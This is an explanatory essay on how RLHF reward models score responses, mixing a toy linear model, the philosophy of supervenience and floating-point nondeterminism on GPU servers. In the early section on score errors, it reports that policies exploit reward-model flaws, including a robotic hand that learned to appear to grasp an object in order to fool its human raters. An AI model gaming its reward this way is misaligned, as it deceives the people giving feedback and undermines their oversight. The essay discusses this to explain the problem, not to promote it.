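# Whether a Reward Model's Value Judgements Are Fixed by Its Internal States

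## What a reward model is and what it outputs

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model is trained on a limited number of these comparisons and can then score any response. Another AI system, called the policy, learns to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect human evaluations of a model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those evaluations, and optimise the policy against the reward model.

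People say that a reward model judges, prefers or even values things because its score stands in for human judgement during training. The network itself processes text using only numbers. If those numbers determine every score, then in one sense they determine the model's value judgements too. Whether they do so in a fuller sense depends on what counts as a judgement, which is hard to discuss without knowing how the network produces its score.

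### From language model to score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its last layer converts an internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the scoring head. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers removed the final layer of a model with six billion parameters and trained the network to output a single number (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

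The scoring head is usually linear. The network passes the prompt and the response through all its layers and arrives, at the last token, at a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The head multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

r = w·h + b

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives this formula, without the constant, as the widely used design. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the network produces an output at every token and that the standard recipe keeps only the last. So any information that affects the score has to reach the last token's list of numbers.

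The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. To connect labels with scores, developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has a hidden positive strength s, and a judge picks A over B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Write each strength as e^r, divide top and bottom by e^r(A), and the rule becomes

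P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert works through the derivation and shows that the probability depends only on the margin, the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

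The constant b cancels in every comparison, so the data cannot determine it, and comparisons leave other things undetermined too. The InstructGPT researchers chose b by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

Those labellers, about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even though the same company had chosen and instructed them all. In a separate experiment, the researchers split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so they matched the labellers about as often as the labellers matched each other. The disagreement among labellers also means that the models were trained on inconsistent judgements about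 which response was better.

### A toy model

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a model small enough to write out. Let the hidden state have just two entries, accuracy a and politeness p, each between 0 and 1, and let the score be

r = 2a + p

so that w = (2, 1) and b = 0. Response A is accurate and curt, with a = 0.9 and p = 0.2. Response B is courteous and mostly wrong, with a = 0.3 and p = 0.9. Then A scores 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 and B scores 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The margin is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A about 62 times in 100.

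If the labeller chooses A, the loss on this pair is 0.47 and the training step widens the margin a little. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 0.97 and the step pushes the margin harder in the other direction. The gradient in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) implies that the strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the label it received, which is 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change the weights.

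### What the score is for, and why an error in it matters

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, groups this with methods that don't change the policy's parameters.

More often, developers train the policy itself, rewarding it with the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution that this training approximates, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(β·r) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A weaker penalty means a larger β. In the toy case, if the policy can write only A or B and starts out writing them equally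 often, it ends up writing A 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 10.

The same exponential applies to errors in the score. Suppose the labellers favoured polite answers, and training therefore produced r = 2a + 2p. A would score 2.2 and B 2.4, and at β = 10 this wrong margin of only 0.2 would make the policy write B, the mostly wrong answer, 88% of the time. Unlike a single bad label, a flaw in the reward model affects every response the policy tries during training. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the model overrates, because they are among those that score well.

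Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it appeared to be reaching the object and they could not tell that it wasn't. The reward model may have been fitted correctly, since it reproduced human approval, but people were approving of behaviour the researchers did not want. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) still describe the scores of learned reward models as proxies for the intended objective on tasks without a checkable answer. They expect the exploitation of errors to become a greater danger as feedback rests less on independent evidence.

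### Score, ranking and verdict

A reward model's "judgement" can mean the score (A gets 2.0), the ranking that the scores imply (A above B), or a verdict about some quality (A is more helpful than B). People often move from the score to the verdict without noticing that the two are different.

Adding the same constant to every score a reward model gives changes none of its predictions, so a score of 2.0 is neither high nor low until it is compared with another score. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute amount of value.

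Some applications use even less information than the margin. Best-of-n uses only which response scores highest. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that Yang and colleagues describe, takes the scores of a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the group contains only A and B, the results are +1 and −1 whether the margin is 0.05 or 0.5, so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one.

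A verdict such as "A is more helpful" goes beyond the score and the ranking. In the toy model, a response with a = 0.55 and p = 0.9 also scores 2.0, though it is less accurate than A and much more polite, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. Reading the margin of 0.5 as a difference in helpfulness assumes that the score measures helpfulness. The labels only partly support that assumption, because they record what people approved of, and people miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

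### Weights, activations and behaviour

One can look for a reward model's judgement in its weights, its activations or its observed behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, such as the 2 and the 1 in the toy model. The activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, such as the 0.9 and the 0.2 for response A. The weights and activations together make up the model's internal state. Observed behaviour is the record of scores that someone has seen the model give, such as 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, without access to what produced them.

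The activations in the toy model have names because someone assigned them. A real reward model's hidden state typically has thousands of unlabelled entries, and the layers beneath it may contain tens of billions of weights. Most of what those weights encode comes from the language model's training on general text, before it was trained on preferences.

Christian and colleagues found that a reward model's scores are influenced by the language model it was built from. They studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, scored variants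 of "Freedom" highest. The new study found the same tendency across the ten models and traced it to the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to such words. The effects were of medium size, and reward models do not usually score one-word answers. Still, the pattern persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, so the preference data alone did not determine the scores.

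### Kinds of reward model in use

The reward models described so far output a single score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls this the standard reward interface in RLHF and names Skywork-Reward-V2 among the strong open examples. Nvidia's researchers used a model of this kind in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), with a linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Open Rubric System* criticises single scores for compressing very different kinds of preferences into one number.

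One remedy is to give the network several heads. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a shared network with a linear head for each attribute, such as correctness or coherence, and another head for overall preference. A version of the toy model with separate heads would return 0.9 and 0.2 for response A, and whoever used the scores would decide how to weigh them. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which grades research questions, has heads for effort, evidence and grounding. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) takes its attribute scores from ArmoRM, an open model of this kind from 2024.

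When a reward model has a separate head for each quality, its output is closer to a value judgement, because each number is labelled with a quality. But the names come from the training labels, so a head labelled "coherence" may respond to coherence or to something correlated with it in the data.

Generative judges are language models that write out an assessment and end with a verdict, without using a scoring head. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then produces a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking of the two. The scores and ranking are separate pieces of text, so they can disagree. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained a judge to follow stated principles, which let the developers steer the policy on matters such as safety. When a training algorithm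 requires a number and the judge has given only a preference, a common solution is to use the probability that the judge assigned to the token expressing that preference. *RRC* (2026) uses this method as its baseline.

A scoring head scores each response separately, so its rankings can never be circular. A judge that compares two responses and outputs only which is better could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

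Sources differ on which design works better. Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail other reward models on the usual tests. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several 2025 papers as evidence that judges tend to generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and leave the policy less room to exploit errors. The newer evidence probably deserves more weight, though it should be discounted somewhat because Nvidia was explaining its own choice of a judge. Both designs remain in use. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its own judge with six other generative models and with Skywork-Reward, which it describes as a leading scalar model.

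### Four claims

To say that a reward model's judgements are fixed by its internal states may mean any of four things. In the toy model all of them hold by construction. The formula leaves nothing else for the score to depend on, three well-chosen test responses would reveal the formula to anyone who knew it was linear, the two features have names, and responses with equal accuracy and politeness get equal scores. For a real reward model each of the four needs its own argument:

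- The weights determine the score. Given the same network and the same input, no other score is possible.
- Tests reveal the score. Someone who has seen the model score enough responses can work out how it would score the rest.
- Internal states show what the score is about. By examining weights and activations, one can tell whether the 2 in 2a + p multiplies accuracy or, say, a confident tone that usually accompanies accuracy.
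- Like cases are scored alike. If someone rewords response A and leaves its accuracy and politeness as they were, the model still prefers it to B.

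## What it means for judgements to be fixed by internal states

If the weights determine the score, or if a model scores like cases alike, then scores cannot differ unless something else differs too. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when two things cannot differ in A without also differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because paintings cannot differ in those without differing in their molecules. But it will probably sell for much less, so price does not supervene on molecules.

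Supervenience must hold across all possible cases, including those missing from a test set. Suppose every long answer in a test set happens to be accurate and every short one inaccurate. Within that set, two answers never differ in accuracy unless they also differ in length. But a long inaccurate answer is possible, so accuracy does not supervene on length.

### Weak, strong and global supervenience

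The exact definitions use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished a weak form from a strong one in the 1980s, and there is also a form that compares whole worlds:

- A weakly supervenes on B if, within any one world, things that are alike in B are alike in A.
- A strongly supervenes on B if things that are alike in B are alike in A even when they belong to different worlds.
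- A globally supervenes on B if any two worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties have the same overall pattern of A-properties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of supervenience that is weak but not strong. If two people in the same world assert the same propositions, either both say something true or neither does, because each proposition is either true or false in that world. Someone in a world with different facts could assert the same propositions and say nothing true. Strong supervenience holds between the volume of a perfect sphere and its surface area, since two spheres of equal volume have equal areas in any world. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, illustrates global supervenience with a dollar bill. A perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places as a real bill but is not a dollar, because being a dollar depends on who printed it and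 where. To guarantee that something is a dollar, we have to hold fixed more of the world than the piece of paper.

Reward models provide examples of all three if we count each possible trained network as a world. Within one network, the same text gets the same score, apart from any variation in how a computer carries out the calculation, but another network may score it differently. The toy model, with weights (2, 1), gives response A a score of 2.0, while a network with the same hidden state and weights (1, 2) gives it 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. So the score supervenes only weakly on the text, but strongly on the text and weights together.

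Being the best of n responses requires the global form. A, which scores 2.0, beats B, which scores 1.5, but loses to any response that scores 2.6. Nobody can tell from A and the weights alone whether the system will return A, because that depends on the other responses in the batch.

### Determinism, reduction and explanation

Determinism means that, given the present state of things and the laws of nature, only one future can follow. Supervenience, as Bennett describes its usual role, concerns how things stand at a single time, as when a table is solid because of how its atoms are arranged. A computer can have either without the other. A reward model that adds 0.1 to every score it gives after noon is deterministic, but its scores do not supervene on its weights and input, since the same response gets 2.0 in the morning and 2.1 in the afternoon. A reward model that instead adds a number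 from a truly random source is not deterministic, but its scores do supervene on the weights, the input and the number drawn.

Reduction requires more than supervenience. On one common view, A-properties reduce to B-properties only if they are the same properties. Identical properties always supervene on each other, but one property can supervene on another without being identical to it. Being accurate supervenes on being inaccurate, for example, because no two answers can differ in one without differing in the other, yet they are different properties. Likewise, an engineer who has all the weights can calculate that a response scores 2.0 without being able to name any quality of responses that the score amounts to.

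Supervenience doesn't explain anything by itself. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but they can't each explain the other. In an example from Bennett, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because arithmetic can't vary at all and so can't vary without a change in her clothes. In 1984 the philosopher Simon Blackburn called supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself" and said the interesting thing was why it held.

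The verb "determine" can obscure this gap because it has a weaker and a stronger sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines determination as the converse of supervenience: B determines A if sameness in B implies sameness in A. By that definition, Sara's T-shirt determines that 2 + 2 = 4, since 2 + 2 = 4 whatever the T-shirt is like. Bennett uses the word for something stronger, and reports that most philosophers now accept that supervenience can hold without determination in that sense. "Fixed" has the same two senses. The weights and input fix the score in the thin sense if no other score is compatible with them, and in the thick sense if they also produce it.

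### Two theses about reward models

With supervenience defined, "the model's judgements are fixed" can mean either of two things, depending on what goes into the base.

Thesis 1: there can be no difference in score without a difference in the weights, the input or the arithmetic that runs them.

Thesis 2: there can be no difference in score without a difference in the evaluation-relevant features of what the model is scoring.

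Evaluation-relevant features are those that ought to affect the score, given what the developers want the model to reward. For a model that marks answers to factual questions, accuracy might be the only such feature. Thesis 1 is about how a machine works, while thesis 2 sets a standard that a machine may fail to meet.

The argument for thesis 1 has three premises:

1. A reward model calculates its score in a finite number of steps, such as multiplying, adding and rounding.
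2. Each step works only on the weights, the input and the results of earlier steps.
3. The arithmetic, meaning the operations, their order, the rounding rule and any random numbers drawn, settles what each step returns for given numbers.

When two runs of a reward model use the same weights, input and arithmetic, the first step performs the same operation on the same numbers in both, so it gives the same result. Each later step uses only values that are already the same in both runs, so its result is also the same. This includes the last step, which outputs the score. Two runs that produce different scores must therefore have differed in the weights, the input or the arithmetic.

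This argument is hard to object to because its defender can always add to the facts that are said to fix the judgement. If a judge model looks something up on a web page that changes between runs, the defender can reply that the page was part of the input. If a computer rounds differently because it processes the same response in a larger batch, the reply is that the arithmetic was different. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, the reply is that the machine did not carry out the arithmetic it was supposed to. These replies are reasonable, but they also show that the thesis rules out very little.

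The claim that ethical properties supervene on all properties whatsoever is an extreme version of this problem in moral philosophy. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this claim is trivial, because an ethical difference is itself a difference in properties. Thesis 1 isn't quite that empty, since the base does not include the score itself. It implies, for example, that a reward model cannot favour a particular customer unless something about the customer gets into the input. But a bathroom scale meets the same condition, because it shows the same reading whenever the spring, load and mechanism are the same. So does a network with random weights that was never trained on human preferences.

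Thesis 1 does not distinguish reward models from the people they imitate. Anyone who thinks that mental states supervene on physical ones will say that a labeller's choice supervenes on the state of her brain and whatever is acting on it. The difference is practical, since a developer can save a network's weights and run them again later, but nobody can restore a labeller's brain to an earlier state.

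We know every multiplication that turns a reward model's weights and input into a score, so we can explain why thesis 1 is true and the score can't change unless the weights or input change. The weights and input therefore fix the score in the thick sense as well as the thin one. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the resulting scores make sense as judgements of value.

### Hare's rule

Thesis 2 closely resembles a rule in ethics that things alike in all descriptive respects must be valued alike. If St Francis is a good man, then a man exactly like him in every non-evaluative respect must be good too. Franzén, in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, uses this example and credits the philosopher R. M. Hare with the earliest systematic discussion of the rule, in 1952. G. E. Moore had stated a similar principle thirty years earlier without using the word "supervenience".

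Hare came back to the subject in a paper of 1984, and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Dislodging Butterflies from the Supervenient*, sets out the argument he gave there. Suppose someone says that a painting is good. According to Hare, she can say so only if she accepts the premises of an inference like this one:

- Everything with features N is good.
- This painting has features N.
- So this painting is good.

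N stands for whatever descriptive features are supposed to make the painting good. If the speaker denies that another painting with features N is good, she contradicts the general principle. She can't keep both verdicts and the principle, so she has to take back one of the verdicts or point to a difference between the paintings and revise the principle to mention it.

Hare held that value judgements prescribe, as commands do, and that prescriptions have no truth value. He therefore thought the general principle was neither true nor false, and that it "holds" only in the sense that the speaker subscribes to it. His argument is about what a person can consistently say once she has called something good, so it doesn't need goodness to be a real property of paintings.

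In 1988 the philosopher James Klagge named two kinds of supervenience thesis, ontological and ascriptive. An ontological thesis is a claim about properties, such as that two acts can't differ in rightness unless they differ in some other way. An ascriptive thesis is a claim about judges, that anyone who treats two cases as ethically different while believing them alike in all the base respects is making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things the mistake might be: a false judgement, an unjustified judgement, the misuse of a word, or an ethical fault. People who disagree about whether ethical properties exist can still agree on an ascriptive thesis.

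Thesis 2 is closer to the ascriptive kind, since it is about scores rather than goodness itself and a reward model can violate it. But Klagge's formulation covers only cases that the judge believes to be alike, and it isn't clear that a reward model believes anything. The nearest substitute is for the model's activations to be alike in both cases, which is different from the cases themselves being alike. Suppose the toy model's scoring head ignores politeness, with weights (2, 0), but the layers beneath it underrate curt answers, so that a curt answer with a true accuracy of 0.9 reaches the head as 0.7. The curt answer scores 1.4 and an equally accurate polite answer scores 1.8. This violates Thesis 2, even though the head applied the same weights to both answers. Similarly, an examiner who marks a script down because she misread the handwriting has made an error, but she hasn't been inconsistent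 in Hare's sense. Both kinds of failure, error and inconsistency, violate Thesis 2, and someone trying to repair the model would need to know which had occurred.

### What consistency does not give

Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts most of what Hare says about consistency but objects that it accounts for only half of what people mean when they say that value supervenes. The other half is that value depends on other features, as a painting is beautiful because of something about it. Hare's argument explains why a speaker who calls one painting good must also call an exact replica good, but not why the goodness of either has anything to do with its colours and forms.

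Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines an "addicted butterfly" that settles at random on a red rose and from then on settles only on red roses. Its behaviour is perfectly consistent, but redness was never a reason for it. He proposes strong supervenience as the remedy. Weak supervenience requires that anything valuable has some natural property N such that everything with N is valuable. The strong form adds that the connection between N and value is necessary, so it holds in every possible world and can't have begun by chance, as the butterfly's habit did.

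Hare claimed only the weak form, under which two exactly similar acts in the same world cannot differ in rightness. This allows acts to be right in one world when they maximise happiness and in another when they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, with nothing to explain the difference. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because if exactly similar acts can differ in rightness between worlds, it is puzzling that they can never differ within one. Franzén says it is well established that Hare, and later Blackburn, mistook a strong relation for a weak one, and that their explanations fail as a result.

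The weak form of thesis 2 applies to a single reward model, because the model's weights correspond to the world in that thesis. The strong form would require all reward models to give the same score to responses with the same relevant features, and they don't. Christian and colleagues found that models built on Llama and models built on Gemma rate the same words differently even after identical preference training. Each model might still give the same score to any two responses that share the relevant features.

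Like the addicted butterfly, a reward model can satisfy thesis 2 and be wrong about everything, because the thesis requires only consistency. For example, a head randomly initialised with weights (−1, 0) computes r = −a, where a is accuracy. It gives equally accurate responses equal scores, so it satisfies thesis 2 with accuracy as the only relevant feature, but it always prefers the less accurate response. A model that scores every response zero also satisfies thesis 2.

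### How thesis 1 can hold while thesis 2 fails

There is a compact way to put the relation between the two theses. Write x for the full text of a response and E(x) for the list of its evaluation-relevant features. With the prompt, the weights and the arithmetic held constant, thesis 1 says that the score is some function of x. Thesis 2 says that it is a function of E(x) alone:

r(x) = g(E(x)) for some function g.

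Many different texts share the same E(x), so a function of the text need not be a function of the features.

The original toy model, r = 2a + p, shows this with two responses. Suppose the task is to mark factual answers, so only accuracy should count and E(x) = a. A curt response with a = 0.9 and p = 0.2 scores 2.0, while a polite one with the same accuracy and p = 0.8 scores 2.6. If thesis 2 held, g(0.9) would have to equal both 2.0 and 2.6, which is impossible for a function. The example doesn't contradict thesis 1, because the two texts are different inputs and the difference in p accounts for the extra 0.6.

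A policy trained against this model would learn to favour the polite version, even though politeness is irrelevant. If it began by writing the two versions equally often, and training multiplied each one's probability by e^(10r), as in the earlier weak-penalty case, it would end up writing the polite one 99.8% of the time. This would not reduce accuracy, but the same weight on politeness can make a worse answer score higher. A response with a = 0.6 and p = 0.9 scores 2.1 and beats the curt response, which is much more accurate. Thesis 2 requires only that equals be scored equally, so the equally accurate pair violates it, but this pair does not, because its responses differ in a relevant feature.

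The thesis needs two qualifications before it can be applied to a real model. First, when the prompt also changes, it makes more sense to compare the margins between responses than their scores, because a bonus that the model adds to every response to one prompt cancels out of the margins. Second, the thesis should not require exact equality, because changing a single word will usually shift a large network's score slightly, so every real model would fail the thesis as stated. It is more useful to ask how large these shifts are compared with the margins between better and worse responses, and how often they reverse a preference, which researchers have measured.

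The choice of features is harder to settle. If politeness counts as relevant after all, the same network with the same weights satisfies thesis 2, because its score depends only on accuracy and politeness. So whether the thesis holds depends on the list of relevant features as well as on the network. If the list includes every detail of the wording, thesis 2 is as safe as thesis 1 and about as uninformative. If it omits a feature that matters, a model that rightly responds to that feature will count as violating the thesis.

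Philosophers have had much the same trouble deciding what ethical properties supervene on. Frank Jackson proposed that they supervene on the properties that descriptive words pick out, and critics replied that our language might lack words for some of the differences that matter. The same worry applies to a list of features for judging answers. Labellers may have good reason to prefer one explanation to another without being able to say what makes it better, and anyone using a list drawn up in advance would treat their reason as noise.

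### Why fixing runs one way

Bennett advises readers to add "and not vice versa" to most claims of supervenience. People who think that the mental supervenes on the physical usually allow that two people could feel the same pain with different brain activity. Likewise, a reward model's weights, input and arithmetic fix its score, but not vice versa. Even the scores of every possible response would not fix the weights, input and arithmetic.

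The simplest demonstration uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a list of incoming weights u_i and an outgoing weight w_i. The unit multiplies the input z by its incoming weights, applies some fixed function φ, and passes the result on. The score is the sum of the units' contributions:

r = w₁φ(u₁·z) + w₂φ(u₂·z) + … + wₙφ(uₙ·z)

If two units in a reward model's hidden layer swap places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the weight file changes but the scores stay the same, at least in exact arithmetic, because the same terms are added in a different order. Ten distinct units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, all giving the same scores. The feed-forward layers in a large language model have thousands of units each and can be reordered in the same way.

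In the toy model, the swap puts politeness ahead of accuracy in the hidden state and changes the head from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Response A then scores 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9, which is still 2.0. (The earlier network with weights (1, 2) gave A only 1.3 because its hidden state had stayed in the old order.)

Like reordering, rescaling can change a network's weights without changing its scores. Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Doubling everything that goes into such a unit doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive number works in place of two, so for each network of this type there are infinitely many others with different weights and identical scores.

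Comparing two reward models' weights is not a reliable way to compare their judgements. Identical weights guarantee identical judgements, given the same input and arithmetic, but models with different weights may agree or disagree. For example, the heads (2, 1) and (1, 2) are about 1.41 apart as points on a plane, yet they give the same judgements on everything if the layers beneath them are rearranged to match. The heads (2, 1) and (2, 0) are only 1 apart, but with the same layers beneath them they disagree about every response that is at all polite.

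### Adding observed behaviour to the base

A record of the model's past scores does not help fix its next one if the base already contains the weights, the input and the arithmetic. Those three allow only one score, so learning that the model gave B a score of 1.5 yesterday rules out nothing more. Earlier tests may still help an engineer check that she has loaded the right file.

The record of past scores matters a great deal to someone who cannot see the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose she knows that the toy model has the form r = w₁a + w₂p, and knows a and p for each response. Before she sees any scores, the first could be anything. She then sees response A score 2.0, so she knows that 0.9w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 2.0. Both (2, 1) and (0, 10) satisfy this equation. Response B would score 1.5 with the first pair of weights and 9 with the second, so she still doesn't know which response the model scores higher.

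If she then sees B score 1.5, she has another equation, 0.3w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1.5, and only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 satisfy both. She can now predict every score the model will give, because she already knew the form of the function and the values of a and p. If she hadn't known how the hidden state was arranged, the same two scores would also have fitted a network with its units in the opposite order.

Her observations changed what she could work out but not the scores, which the model's weights had fixed before she tested anything. Supervenience alone can't express the difference between predicting a score and fixing it, because each score also supervenes on a complete record of every score the model would ever give. Two models with the same record must give response A the same score, since that score is in the record. The record would let her predict every score, but it wouldn't explain why the model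 gives any of them.

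## When the same weights give different scores

According to Thesis 1, a reward model's score can differ only if the weights, the input or the arithmetic differ. The arithmetic can change even on the same server. The same weights can give the same response slightly different scores a minute apart, because computers round after each addition and a busy server doesn't always add the numbers in the same order.

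### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

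Computers do this in binary. Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits after the leading 1. Another 16-bit format, fp16, keeps 10, and the 32-bit fp32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16, the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if 0.0016 and 1 are added first. In fp32, both orders give the same total.

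A reward model's scoring head adds up thousands of products to get one score, and the layers beneath it calculate sums of similar length for every token. The order of addition can change the result of any of these sums.

### Why a server changes the order

Servers process several requests together, in a batch, to make better use of a graphics processor (GPU). Small programs called kernels carry out the individual operations, such as multiplying two matrices. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained how batch size can affect the results. When a batch is large, a kernel can have each of the GPU's cores compute whole sums. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial results. Splitting a sum changes how its numbers are grouped, which changes the rounding.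 Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a response's score can depend on this too.

Thinking Machines Lab says that a language model's calculation from input to output normally uses no operation that adds results in whatever order the GPU's cores finish, and that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time. This contradicts the common explanation that scores differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to thread scheduling. Later measurements support the lab. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), changing the batch size altered a model's scores, but repeating a run with the same batch reproduced them exactly.

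The dispute bears on thesis 1. If the score depended on the order in which the cores finished, it would depend on timing that nobody records. But a server can record the batch it ran, and anyone who reruns that batch on the same system should get the same score.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the dependence by adding each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for every input shape, which reduced speed by about 20% compared with the standard library. Attention, the operation that draws information from earlier tokens, is harder because its sums can be so long that the kernel has to split them. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 under one load and use a different number of pieces under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size at 256, for example, so it always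 splits 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

To test the kernels, the laboratory gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to choose the most probable token at every step. With ordinary kernels it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels all 1,000 were identical throughout, but the model ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant kernels, and 42 with a better attention kernel. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic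 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

### How rounding breaks a tie

Between 8 and 16, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Suppose a reward model's final sums are 10.03 for one response and 10.01 for another. Both round to 10.0, so the responses tie. Then the server gets busier, the order of addition changes, and the first sum becomes 10.032. This is just above 10.03125, the midpoint between 10.0 and 10.0625, so it rounds up, and a drift of 0.002 makes the first response win by 0.0625. If the policy is being trained with GRPO on these two responses alone, that win has the same effect as one by a large margin, whereas the tie would have provided no learning signal.

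Rounding can also keep the constant b from cancelling. Suppose b adds 100 to scores of 2.1 and 2.0. The bf16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so 102.1 rounds to 102.0 and the two scores become equal. Keeping scores near zero avoids this. So does calculating the head in fp32, although that can't undo rounding in earlier layers.

A reward model scores text that is already written, so a small drift in its calculations can't change the text being scored. If no score drifts by more than d, two responses whose scores differ by more than 2d can't switch order, because at worst the higher score falls by d and the lower one rises by d. Only closer scores can switch, and d is usually more than one rounding step because every layer contributes to the drift.

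### How large the drift is

Searches for a direct measurement on a scalar reward model turned up none, so the evidence comes from systems that do similar arithmetic.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much batching changes the gap between a language model's two highest-scoring next tokens. This gap is like a margin, because the model's choice flips when the gap changes sign. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32,640 next-token choices, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The choice changed 320 times in bf16, 45 times in fp16 and never in fp32. Rerunning the sequences one at a time changed nothing. In another fp16 run, all 62 flips occurred where the gap had been below 0.05, though only 4.3% of the choices had gaps that small.

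About half the bf16 gaps did not change, and the smallest change among the rest was 0.0625, one step of the format. But roughly one in a thousand changed by 0.375, or six steps, so two scores can be several steps apart and still count as a near-tie.

The researchers also found that a version of the model gave the same results at every batch size they tried when the sequences were 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, using batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the gaps. A developer who tested a reward model on responses of only one length might therefore wrongly conclude that its scores were repeatable.

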